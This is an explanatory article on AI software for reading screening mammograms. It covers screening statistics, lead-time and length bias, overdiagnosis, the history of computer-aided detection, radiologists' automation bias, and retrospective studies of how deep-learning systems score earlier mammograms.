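# AI reading of screening mammograms: earlier detection of breast cancer, interval cancers and over-reliance by radiologists

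## How breast screening works and what "earlier" means

In breast cancer screening, women who have no symptoms are given routine breast X-rays, called mammograms. The aim is to find cancers while they are small and before they spread, when treatment is more likely to work. Randomised trials showed that mammography lowers deaths from breast cancer by an estimated 20 to 25% or more, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on screening. England's health service screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 for every 1,000 women screened (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026).

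Someone has to read every screening mammogram, and more than 99 in 100 lead to no cancer diagnosis. Over the past decade, companies and research groups have trained machine-learning software to do part of this reading, and many report that it flags cancers before radiologists do. "Before" can mean several things. The software may flag a tumour that would have become a lump six months later, one that the next routine mammogram would have caught anyway, or one that would never have caused the woman any problems. Telling these apart requires knowing how screening runs and how researchers count its successes.

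### From X-ray to biopsy

A standard examination produces four images: each breast from above, and each breast from the side at a slant. In most European programmes, two people read the images (double reading), and each decides whether the woman can wait for her next routine appointment or should be called back for further tests (recall). If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides (arbitration or consensus). At the recall appointment, staff take more images, often with ultrasound as well, and if the finding still looks suspicious, a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle. Only this biopsy or later surgery confirms a cancer. In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads the mammogram, so a cancer that the radiologist misses is not found until it causes symptoms or the woman has her next screening.

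The two readers in European screening are less independent than the scheme suggests. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations from north-east Scotland, where the second reader could look up the first reader's opinion before deciding. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more years of experience than they did, and less often with those who had fewer. The pairs who agreed most found neither more nor fewer cancers than the others, though many pairs had read too few mammograms for a modest difference to show. Local rules also differ. Among the five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, four let one reader see the other's decision, and two sent every proposed recall to arbitration, even when both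 readers agreed.

Arbitration dismisses many of the women whom a reader has flagged. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, used records of 401,682 English women whose two readers did not see each other's decisions. At first screenings, at least one reader flagged 12.4% of women, and the services recalled 7.5%. Readers disagreed less at later screenings because they could compare the new images with old ones. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that in an Oslo trial with four separate readings per woman, the consensus panel dismissed 75% of the women flagged in at least one reading. Arbitration can therefore dismiss a correct flag, whether a radiologist or an AI system raised it.

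Countries also differ widely in the ages they screen and how often. The English service invites women from 50 up to the age of 71 every three years. The Dutch programme covers ages 50 to 75 and the German one 50 to 69, both every two years. American women are screened at less regular intervals, but more than four in five examinations in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) followed the previous one by 12 to 35 months. (Tomosynthesis is a newer form of mammography that builds a layered picture from X-rays taken at several angles.) The table compares those benchmarks with English data, Dutch figures from *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* and German figures from *German mammography screening program* (Heinze, Czwikla and colleagues, 2023). Its last column of figures shows interval cancers, which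 are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

| Programme | Screening interval | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 screened | Interval cancers per 1,000 screened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2012–14, first / later screenings | 3 years | 7.5% / 3.0% | 8.3 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 2.0 | Quinn and colleagues |
| Netherlands, 1999–2019, first / later screenings | 2 years | 5.2% / 2.0% | 7.3 / 6.2 | 1.8 / 1.6 | *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* |
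| Germany, 2010–16, later screenings | 2 years | – | 5.5 | 2.2 | Heinze and colleagues |
| United States, 2011–18, tomosynthesis / digital mammography | mostly 1 to 3 years | 8.3% / 10.3% | 5.8 / 5.3 | 0.8 / 0.8 (12 months only) | Onega and colleagues |

The American interval cancer rate looks low because it counts only cancers found within 12 months of screening, so it isn't comparable with the European rates. In Germany, about two thirds of interval cancers surfaced in the second year. The difference in recall rates is more informative. At later screenings, American radiologists recall several times as many women as Dutch ones but find a roughly similar number of cancers. As a result, 93 to 95 of every 100 recalled American women do not have breast cancer, compared with about 80 in north-east Scotland.

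### From pixels to a score

Current reading systems are neural networks. They take in a mammogram as a grid of several million numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and pass it through many layers of simple calculations. In the early layers, each calculation multiplies a small patch of neighbouring pixels by a set of weights and adds up the results. The output is high where the patch contains, for example, an edge or a bright speck. Later layers combine these outputs over wider areas, and their values are high where there are larger patterns, such as a cluster of specks or a mass with a spiky margin. The last layer combines the results into one number.

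The network's weights start as random numbers. Developers run the network on a large collection of old mammograms with known outcomes, compare each output with the known outcome, and adjust the weights to bring the output closer to it. Nobody programs in rules such as "a spiky margin is suspicious". Many systems also score each part of the image. They outline the parts that score above a set level, producing the marks on a radiologist's screen, and typically base the score for the whole examination on the most suspicious parts of the four images.

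The score is best read as a ranking. An 8 on a ten-point scale does not mean an 80% chance of cancer. Suppose a population has 9 cancers per 1,000 women. Even if the top tenth of scores included every cancer, which no system achieves, 91 of every 100 women with those scores would not have cancer.

Someone must then choose the threshold, the score above which the software flags an examination. With a lower threshold, the software flags more of the cancers but also more of the healthy women, so sensitivity (the share of cancers that a test flags) rises and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom it leaves unflagged) falls.

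Radiologists also have a threshold, though an unwritten one. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 21 Dutch radiologists, who marked each examination in their ordinary work on a scale from no suspicion to highest suspicion. The researchers followed the women for two years and used the 40,829 scores to calculate how many cancers the radiologists would have found at other thresholds. The radiologists flagged 2.26% of examinations. Flagging one percentage point more would have found 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 women, about one for every 34 extra flags. Flagging one point fewer would have missed 0.65 per 1,000, or one cancer for every 15 flags avoided. The number of cancers found per extra recall therefore falls steeply, and the Dutch radiologists were already working near the point where it drops. A claim that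 software finds more cancers than radiologists is hard to interpret without the recall rate, because radiologists could also find more by recalling more women.

### Reader, triage or aid

A programme can use the score in three ways. The software can act as a reader, usually replacing one of the two people in double reading. If it flags a woman and the remaining human does not, her case goes to arbitration. In triage, the score determines how many people read the examination. A high score brings two readers, while a low score may lead to one or, in the most far-reaching designs, none. As an aid, the software shows its score and marked regions on the screen, and the radiologist does the reading. One product can be used in more than one of these ways, and the Swedish randomised trial combined triage with marks on the screen.

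The risks depend on how the software is used. If it replaces one of two readers, only one radiologist is left to catch a cancer it misses. In triage, a cancer with a low score may not be seen by any radiologist. When the software is an aid, the number of readers stays the same, but radiologists see its assessment while still forming their own.

That can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, against one's own evidence. A radiologist may recall a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow, or notice a faint distortion but dismiss it because the software left it unmarked. The opposite error is under-reliance, which means dismissing a machine's suggestion when it is correct. This can happen at the radiologist's screen or in a consensus meeting, and the outcome for the woman is the same as if the software had never flagged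 her. De Vries and colleagues had seen junior readers rely on senior ones and expected an AI reader to influence people in much the same way. They cited an experiment in which wrong AI opinions misled radiologists at every level of experience.

Daily practice does little to correct either habit. If software flags women at about the American recall rate, a radiologist who dismisses every flag will be right more than nine times in ten. A radiologist who trusts the software whenever it flags nothing will be right even more often, since nearly all unflagged women do not have breast cancer. Radiologists learn of a missed cancer months or years later, if at all.

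### Lead time

Most breast tumours pass through a period, called the sojourn time, when a mammogram can show them but the woman notices nothing. *Breast cancer tumor growth estimated through mammography screening data* puts the average at about three years, and *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* puts it at 3.7 to 3.9 years, depending on age. The time varies widely between tumours, with a standard deviation of five years in the first paper. Larger tumours are easier to detect, and the first paper's growth model estimates that mammography detects 26% of tumours 5 millimetres across and 91% of those 10 millimetres across.

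Lead time is the time between detection by screening and the point when symptoms would have led to diagnosis. Researchers have to estimate it with a model, because women are treated before those symptoms appear. In *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme*, Tomšič, Zadnik and colleagues (2025) used each woman's tumour size and screening history to estimate a median lead time of 1.23 years. A quarter of the screen-detected cancers had an estimated lead time under about six months, and a quarter had one over two and a half years. The model used growth rates from Swedish women because Slovenia lacked size measurements for its interval cancers, so the estimates assume that tumours grow alike in both countries.

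Lead time makes survival statistics misleading. A woman who finds a lump in March 2030 and dies of breast cancer in March 2034 has survived four years from diagnosis. If a mammogram had revealed the tumour in March 2028, but earlier treatment had made no difference to its course, she would still have died in March 2034 and her survival from diagnosis would have been six years. For a hundred women like her, screening would raise five-year survival from 0 to 100% without extending any of their lives, and each would spend two more years as a cancer patient.

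This is lead-time bias. In *Assessing lead time bias due to mammography screening*, Syriopoulou, Gasparini and colleagues (2022) simulated its effect among Swedish women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. They held every date of death fixed, so screening could not extend anyone's life, but it still changed the apparent loss of life expectancy after a diagnosis by up to 0.61 years.

Screening does help some women. After subtracting the modelled lead time, Tomšič and colleagues estimated that ten-year survival among cancer patients invited to screening was 4.3 percentage points higher than it would have been without invitations. That amounts to 22 deaths avoided per 100,000 women, with a wide margin of 8 to 35. The correction matters because the raw survival gap between screen-detected and other cancers includes both the benefit and the lead-time artefact.

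### Slow tumours and harmless ones

Length bias also contributes to that raw gap. If a programme screens every two years, a tumour that stays visible on a mammogram without causing symptoms for four years will be present at two appointments. One that goes from visible to palpable in six months has a one in four chance of being present at any appointment. Screening therefore finds a larger share of slow tumours than of fast ones. Slow tumours tend to be less deadly whenever they are found, so screen-detected patients do better on average even if screening itself has no benefit. The extra cancers found with software are also detected at scheduled screens, so length bias can affect them too.

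Some tumours grow so slowly that the woman would die of something else before they caused any symptoms. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis. The usual concern is in-situ cancer (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, because it may or may not become invasive. An overdiagnosed woman is exposed to the harms of treatment without any benefit, and neither she nor her doctors will ever know that the treatment was unnecessary.

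Researchers disagree about how often overdiagnosis happens. Andersen, Törnberg and colleagues (2014), in *A simple way to measure the burden of interval cancers*, cite estimates of 1 to 5% of breast cancers, based on Danish and Florentine data. Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark*, got 35% when they compared unadjusted cancer rates in Danish areas with and without screening. Much of the disagreement is about how to adjust the rates. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so some excess of cancers is expected at screening ages, followed by a drop later. Only the excess that the later drop doesn't offset is overdiagnosis. Andersen and colleagues think the high estimates mostly reflect poor adjustment. The Slovenian model also gave a low figure, about 2% of cancers, but it excluded in-situ cancer.

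### Counting what screening missed

The standard report card for a programme is its sensitivity:

programme sensitivity = screen-detected cancers ÷ (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers)

Heinze and colleagues counted 10,916 screen-detected and 4,158 interval cancers among nearly two million German screenings, which gives a sensitivity of 72%. The estimate depends heavily on which later cancers are included. In the English data of Quinn and colleagues, 3,539 cancers were found at screening and 813 in the three years after it, for a sensitivity of 81%. Another 2,504 were found at the next scheduled screening. Counting these as missed lowers sensitivity to 52%, although some of them will not have been visible, or will not have existed, at the first screening. Next-round cancers were three times as common as interval cancers, so AI that detects tumours "earlier" has many more next-round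 cancers than interval cancers to find.

Overdiagnosis raises programme sensitivity. At the German rates of 5.5 screen-detected and 2.2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, sensitivity is 71%. Suppose software adds one detection per 1,000. If that tumour would have surfaced before the next appointment, there are now 6.5 screen-detected and 1.2 interval cancers, and sensitivity rises to 84%. If the tumour was harmless, the rates are 6.5 and 2.2, and sensitivity still rises to 75%, even though the only result is that one woman was treated needlessly. Sensitivity also rises to 75% if the software catches a next-round cancer one round early. That cancer is found earlier, but whether this helps the woman is an open question. Andersen and colleagues concede that their own measure, the share of cancers that are interval cancers, has the same weakness, because it is one minus programme sensitivity.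 Dividing by the number of women instead of the number of cancers avoids the problem.

Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened is therefore the better early measure of benefit. Finding a tumour that would never have caused symptoms cannot lower this rate. It falls only if screening catches cancers that were about to cause symptoms, which are often dangerous. In *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women’s Health Initiative Trials*, American women whose cancer appeared within a year of a negative mammogram died of breast cancer at 1.69 times the rate of women with screen-detected cancer. After adjustment for tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes, the ratio fell to 1.34 and the difference was no longer statistically clear, which is consistent with late detection explaining part of the higher mortality. Cancers that appeared more than a year after the mammogram showed no clear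 difference in mortality.

Better reading of mammograms would catch only some interval cancers earlier. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, found that when radiologists re-examine the earlier mammogram, they judge only 20 to 25% of interval cancers to have been missed. Most of the others had left no visible trace, or only a minimal one. Software could detect many of those earlier only by responding to signs that experts cannot see even in hindsight.

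The interval cancer rate is a stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which screening aims to reduce. A trial that counts deaths needs a very large number of women and many years. A fall in interval cancers may overstate the benefit, because some of those cancers would have responded just as well to treatment six months later, and others had already spread by the time of the mammogram. Tomosynthesis shows how slowly the evidence arrives. *Interval breast cancer rates for tomosynthesis vs mammography population screening* (Libesman, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten prospective studies and found that tomosynthesis detected 42% more cancers than ordinary digital mammography. Interval cancers fell by 16%, but the margin of error included no fall. In the studies that compared women from the same place and period, the drop was a clearer 28%. More than ten years after the first trials began,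 it was still unknown whether tomosynthesis lowers deaths from breast cancer.

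## Computer-aided detection in the United States, 1998 to 2018

American radiologists were using software to help them read mammograms long before deep learning. On 26 June 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the M1000 ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology, which marked suspicious places on screening mammograms. Within about a decade, radiologists were using such software on most American screening mammograms. Studies of how it affected women were the first large test of computer assistance in mammography, and most of the American results were disappointing.

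### How the older software worked

The developers of computer-aided detection software chose what it should search for, chiefly clusters of calcium specks and dense patches, and wrote procedures for measuring them, such as counting how many specks lay close together. This older software could use only those measurements, whereas a neural network learns such features from examples.

Radiologists were supposed to read the films as usual first, then look at the marks and check those places again. The marks were meant to guard against oversights. They did not indicate whether a spot was cancer, and the radiologist could dismiss any of them.

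Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that the ImageChecker put about two marks on each examination. A radiologist who screened 1,000 women therefore saw about 2,000 marks and had to dismiss nearly all of them, because only four or five of the women had cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, software of this type marked 10 of 11 examinations on which radiologists had missed a cancer and 73 of 89 examinations from women without cancer, so a mark did little to distinguish the two groups.

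### Approval and payment

The evidence for approval came from collections of selected mammograms. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that radiologists' detection in these studies had risen from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, describe one way of estimating such a benefit. Researchers checked whether the software marked a cancer and how many radiologists, working without it, had thought the same spot needed follow-up. The potential gain was the marked cancers that radiologists had passed over. Later experiments cast doubt on two assumptions behind this method, that radiologists act on correct marks and that they search just as carefully when they know marks are coming.

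In reader studies, radiologists did find more cancers with the software, but they also flagged more healthy women. In the comparison of double reading and software, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later had an interval cancer. With the software they flagged 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, and 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. If the same changes held in a programme with 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, radiologists would catch one more of these cancers for every 350 extra recalls.

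Payment drove the adoption of computer-aided detection more than evidence did. Radiologists read fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms with the software in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software, and by 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74%. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* attributes the rapid uptake to approval and reimbursement. Medicare eventually paid about 7 dollars per examination and many private insurers paid more than 20, bringing the national cost to over 400 million dollars a year.

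### Three large studies

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, published a study of 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 ordinary clinics in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the clinics installed the ImageChecker during those years, so the team could compare them before and after installation.

After installing the software, the clinics recalled about three more women in every 100 and performed 20% more biopsies per mammogram. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before. In-situ cancers rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found, probably because the software was good at marking calcium specks. Fenton's team estimated that finding each additional cancer required 157 more recalls and 15 more biopsies. The Dutch radiologists in the study by van der Waal and colleagues would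 have needed about 34 extra flags per additional cancer, though they started from a much lower recall rate, where each extra recall is more likely to find a cancer.

The rise in recalls could have meant only that the software made radiologists more cautious, so Fenton's team also compared overall accuracy, the probability that a radiologist rates a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Extra caution should leave this figure unchanged, because it lowers the threshold for recall without changing how radiologists rank the mammograms. Overall accuracy was 0.919 without the software and 0.871 with it, which suggests that radiologists using the software were worse at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. A 2011 follow-up of 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, reported in Radiology Today, again found lower specificity, no better detection, and invasive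 tumours that were no smaller or less advanced.

The British trial CADET II, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested whether one reader with the software could replace two readers without it. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres, and 28 of every 30 had their mammograms read both ways, which allowed a comparison on the same images. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with the software found 198. The single reader with the software recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for double reading, a small but statistically significant difference.

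In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, of which radiologists had read 495,818 with the software. By then digital mammography was replacing film and the software had been through several versions. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without it. There was also no sign that the software reduced interval cancers. In the 12 months after screening, there were 0.76 per 1,000 with the software and 0.62 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

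Lehman's team then looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software. These radiologists caught 83% of cancers with it and 90% without it. The researchers advised caution because the result came from a subgroup and radiologists may have used the software on harder cases. Fenton's commentary on the study, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, urged Congress to stop paying for the software and argued for testing new technology on large samples before investing in it widely.

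### Why the results differ

| Study | What one reader with software was compared with | Sensitivity, comparison / software | Recall rate, comparison / software | Cancers in software group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team, US, 1998–2002 | Usually one reader, same clinics earlier | 80.4% / 84.0% | 10.1% / 13.2% | 156 |
| CADET II, England | Two readers, same mammograms | 87.7% / 87.2% | 3.4% / 3.9% | 227 |
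| Lehman's team, US, 2003–09 | One reader, other mammograms | 87.3% / 85.3% | 9.1% / 8.7% | 2,520 |

CADET II, the favourable result, made a tougher comparison because it tested a single reader with software against two readers. Earlier studies had found that a second reader raises cancer detection by 4 to 14%. If the English pairs had that advantage, the software must have helped the single reader about as much, but the trial could not confirm this because no group had a single reader without software. Matching two readers was also more useful in England, where it could free up a radiologist. In the United States there was usually no second reader to replace, so the software had to find additional cancers to justify its cost.

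The American studies do not rule out a small gain. Only 156 women in Fenton's software group had cancer, and the team calculated that a reliable answer on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms. In Lehman's much larger study, the margin of error on the detection rate was from 16% fewer cancers to 15% more. That range includes a benefit the size of a second reader's but excludes the 20% that optimists had hoped for. Both studies were observational, so differences between clinics or patients could have hidden a gain or produced an apparent loss. CADET II largely avoided that problem because the same mammograms were read both ways.

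Not all American results were negative. A group led by Gromet found that the software improved a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Robert Nishikawa, a University of Chicago researcher who worked on such software, told AuntMinnie that the key number was how many cancers radiologists missed, since the software could only help with those. With about five cancers per 1,000 women, that number is small in any one clinic.

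Fenton's team found a rise in recalls, but Lehman's team later found none. Radiologists may have learned to ignore most of the software's marks. To test for a learning period, Lehman's team left out each radiologist's first year with the software. The results stayed the same, but many of the radiologists had probably already used the earlier film version.

### When the software left a cancer unmarked

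Averages like these cannot show what happens on a single mammogram. Alberdi and colleagues, reliability engineers and psychologists at City University in London, tested what readers do when the software is wrong. They chose 60 examinations, 30 with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the ImageChecker had missed. It had placed no mark on nine of these, and its marks on the other eleven were in the wrong place. Twenty British readers judged the set with the marks, and another 19 without them.

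Readers with the software recalled 52% of the cancers, and readers without it recalled 68%. The gap was widest for the nine unmarked cancers, at 21% against 46%. Some of the cancers may have been invisible even to experts, so the researchers recalculated without six doubtful ones. The gap on unmarked cancers remained, at 33% against 54%.

The researchers suggested that readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or may have noticed something odd and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. Either would be automation bias, and the second would mean that readers were using the software for a judgement it was not built to make. Their reliance had some basis in experience, because all 20 had taken part in an earlier trial where each set of 60 examinations contained only one or two cancers that the software had left unmarked. Of the ten who later filled in a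 questionnaire, four thought the software had missed no larger a share of cancers than before, and five found its marks more useful.

The experiment has clear weaknesses. The researchers ran the group without software only after the first results had surprised them, so they could not assign readers at random. Half the women in the test set had cancer, a far higher share than in routine screening. Still, an American reader study found a smaller effect in the same direction. According to the medical magazine Patient Care, radiologists working alone detected 37.4% of the cancers the software had not marked, compared with 30.1% when they used the software, while detection of marked cancers barely changed.

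Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the earlier British trial, in which 50 readers each judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. The trial had found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis estimated how the effect varied with each reader's skill at separating cancers from healthy cases and with the difficulty of each cancer, measured by how many readers missed it unaided. With the software, the 44 weaker readers gained 1.6 percentage points in sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers, while the six strongest lost 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones. These changes amount to about 32 more correct recalls by the weaker readers and 13 fewer by the strongest.

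The loss was measured from about 90 decisions by six people, and the researchers set the cutoff between strong and weak readers after seeing the data. They also identified the strongest readers by their scores without software. Some of those scores will have been high by luck, and such scores tend to fall on a second reading with or without software. The researchers thought this effect was minor, but it could account for part of the drop. A more secure finding is that the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, where readers most needed help.

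Radiologists also dismissed correct marks. In a 300-case experiment that Nishikawa presented in 2006, they rejected 70% of them, usually because they thought the finding was benign, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) still found in *Clinically missed cancer* that the software reduced errors. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer correct marks and benefited more from the software, according to Health Imaging. Nishikawa's group pointed out that a radiologist who recognises only a third of the correct marks may need to read several thousand mammograms to discover that the software is useful. This under-reliance would help explain why large studies found so little benefit from the software, even though it marked cancers that radiologists had missed.

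### What carries over to deep learning

Deep-learning systems make far fewer false marks than the older computer-aided detection systems did. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled nine studies of these systems and estimated that they flag 73% of cancers and leave 92% of healthy women unflagged. Among 1,000 women, 9 of whom have cancer, the systems would flag about 82 women, 6 or 7 of them correctly. Only about one flag in 12 is correct, but there are few enough for a radiologist to take each one seriously. Because accuracy varied so much between studies, Ciurescu and colleagues advise every programme to test a system locally first. Even so, the recall and biopsy figures from Fenton's clinics are a poor guide to what newer systems will do.

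Better software may make the problem of unmarked cancers worse. Among the same 1,000 women, about 918 would have no flag, and two or three of them would have cancer. With so few misses, radiologists would more easily get into the habit of reading unflagged mammograms less carefully, and the habit would be harder to notice. Inside Precision Medicine reported that experiments with simulated AI have since found automation bias in radiologists too.

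The overlap between human and machine errors matters as much as it did in 1998. Software that misses the same cancers as the radiologist does not help find more cancers, however accurate it is on the rest. Learned features could make a system's errors less like a radiologist's, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether they do. To find out, researchers have to run the system on mammograms that radiologists passed as normal, from women who turned out to have cancer.

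## Running AI on old mammograms of women later diagnosed

Researchers can test AI on cancers that radiologists missed without recruiting new patients, because screening programmes store their mammograms and cancer registries record which women were later diagnosed. Most claims that AI detects breast cancer years ahead come from these retrospective studies.

Researchers use a registry to find women whose cancer was diagnosed after a negative screening. They run the software on each woman's last mammogram before the diagnosis, and sometimes on older ones. A cancer counts as flagged if the score is above a chosen threshold. Some teams also check whether the software marked the place where the tumour was later found, and have radiologists re-read the old images to judge whether anything was visible there. Because this is done years after the women's treatment, these studies can't show what a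 radiologist would have done with the mark at the time.

### Interval cancers on the previous mammogram

In an early and much-cited study, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) collected the previous mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden with interval cancers from 2013 to 2017. They used Transpara, software that scores each examination from 1 to 10. Its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, which employed one of the four authors, calibrates it so that about a tenth of all screened women get each score. To limit hindsight bias, two radiologists looked at every old mammogram before they saw the later images of the cancer.

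The software gave 143 of the 429 examinations, or 33%, the top score. Random scoring would have given it to about 43. In 47 of the 143, the radiologists found no sign of cancer even in hindsight, and in another 13 they saw the cancer but the software had not marked it correctly. In the remaining 83, or 19% of all the examinations, the cancer was at least faintly visible and the software had marked it correctly.

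Recalling every woman with the top score would mean recalling 10% of women, whereas the Swedish programme recalls about 3%. The share of interval cancers fell from 19% to 11% at a threshold that flags 4% of women, and to below 5% at one that flags 1%. Lång and colleagues called the potential gain modest. They also noted that radiologists reviewing only mammograms from women with cancer tend to judge more of them "missed" than they would in a mixed set.

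Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, guarded against that in Switzerland by hiding 90 normal mammograms among the cancers. Their three radiologists judged 31% of the interval cancers potentially missed, compared with 39% that the Swedish pair considered visible. The software, ProFound AI, could process only 119 of the 242 mammograms because the rest came from older X-ray machines. It gave 25% of the 119 a score of 50 or more out of 100, less than twice the 13% its maker reports for women without cancer.

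*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of Transpara on 46 interval cancers from Bergen, Norway. The software places marks only on examinations that score 8 or higher. It marked the right place in 16 cases (35%) and a wrong place in 11 (24%), and it left the other 19 unmarked. In 10 of the 16 correctly marked cases, the mark matched the tumour in only one of the two views of the breast. Counting only cancers that the radiologists could also see reasonably well reduced the 16 to 10, or 22% of the total. With 46 cancers, a few cases either way would change these percentages noticeably.

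Other software gives results in the same range. In the retrospective British study of 115,973 women, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system flagged 25% of interval cancers. Oberije, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report 32% for a system made by Kheiron, which employed some of the team, in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The first human reader had flagged only 7% of the same 293 cancers.

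Much of that contrast comes from how the cases were selected, because a cancer becomes an interval cancer only if the programme's readers did not detect it at screening. Among the 1,718 cancers found at screening in the same British data, the first reader had flagged 91% and the software 86%. Over all 2,011 cancers, the software flagged 1,568 and the first reader 1,581. The software flagged some cancers that the first reader did not, which makes it useful as a second opinion but not a better reader overall.

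### Scores that rise before the diagnosis

Several Norwegian studies have followed the same women over multiple screenings. Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, ran Lunit's commercial software on three consecutive mammograms from each of 116,495 women, taken two years apart. Lunit had no part in the study. Of these women, 1,607 were diagnosed with cancer at the third screening or in the two years after it.

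For cancers found at the third screening, the average score of the affected breast rose from 19 out of 100 four years earlier to 31 two years earlier and 83 at diagnosis. The average score of the other breast fell slightly, and that of women without cancer stayed at about 7. But four years before diagnosis, half of the affected breasts scored below 4, so a minority with high scores pulled the average up.

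The researchers also calculated the probability that a woman with a later screen-detected cancer scored higher than a woman without cancer. It was 64% four years before diagnosis, 73% two years before and 97% on the mammogram that led to the diagnosis, compared with 50% by chance. They then flagged the top 1% of scores. On the first mammogram, this flagged 73 of the 1,607 future cancers (4.5%) and 849 of the 114,888 women who stayed free of cancer, or about 12 healthy women for every future cancer flagged.

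A high score four years before diagnosis could mean that the software responds to the early tumour, or to something else in the breast. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, compared the software's marks with the site of the later cancer. They studied 281 women whose cancer was found at screening and who had two earlier mammograms. Lunit's software had scored 43 of them in the top tenth on both. Its marks lay on that site in 26 of the 43 women four years before diagnosis, and in 35 two years before. A research system from the Norwegian Computing Center did about as well.

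Those results suggest that some of the high scores come from the developing cancer or tissue that turns into it, but few of the marks would have helped a radiologist at the time. Two radiologists who knew where the cancer would appear re-read the mammograms from four years before diagnosis. In 23 of the 26 correctly marked cases, they saw nothing or a vague finding that would probably not have led to recall. Of the original 281 women, three had a correct mark four years ahead on a finding the radiologists considered significant.

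### Detection scores and risk scores

A detection score measures how strongly the mammogram suggests a cancer already present. It comes with a location that a radiologist can enlarge, compare with older images and, if necessary, biopsy. A risk score estimates the chance that a woman will be diagnosed with cancer within the next few years. It can draw on age, breast density and the texture of the whole breast, so a high score may come without a specific spot to examine. The usual response is an earlier next mammogram or an additional type of scan. The Swiss researchers' software produces both kinds of score for the same examination.

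*Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model on 20,187 Swedish examinations. When each model was set to flag as many cancers as the two human readers had found, which was 71% of those diagnosed within two years, ScreenPoint's detection model wrongly flagged 2.9% of healthy examinations and its risk model flagged 6.0%. The risk model did better on mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal. It ranked the mammogram of a woman later diagnosed with an interval cancer above that of a healthy woman 81% of the time, compared with 76% for the detection model.

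Detection and risk models overlap because a small tumour is a reason to expect a diagnosis, and ScreenPoint's risk model includes the detection score among its inputs. Detection software can also serve as a rough risk model, as Gjesvik and colleagues suggest. But if its score is high four years before diagnosis and no radiologist can find a lesion at the spot it marked, the result is in practice an estimate of risk. Calling it a detection implies that a doctor could have diagnosed the cancer that day.

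News reports often blur this difference. In July 2024 the businessman Anand Mahindra shared a post on X about AI and early signs of breast cancer, and it went viral. Al Bawaba's *AI predicts breast cancer risk 5 years in advance, study goes viral* (2024) traced the post to a January 2021 study of risk models by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *The CancerInSight Initiative*, MIT's model, Mirai, estimates a woman's five-year risk from her mammogram to help a doctor decide how soon she should have her next one.

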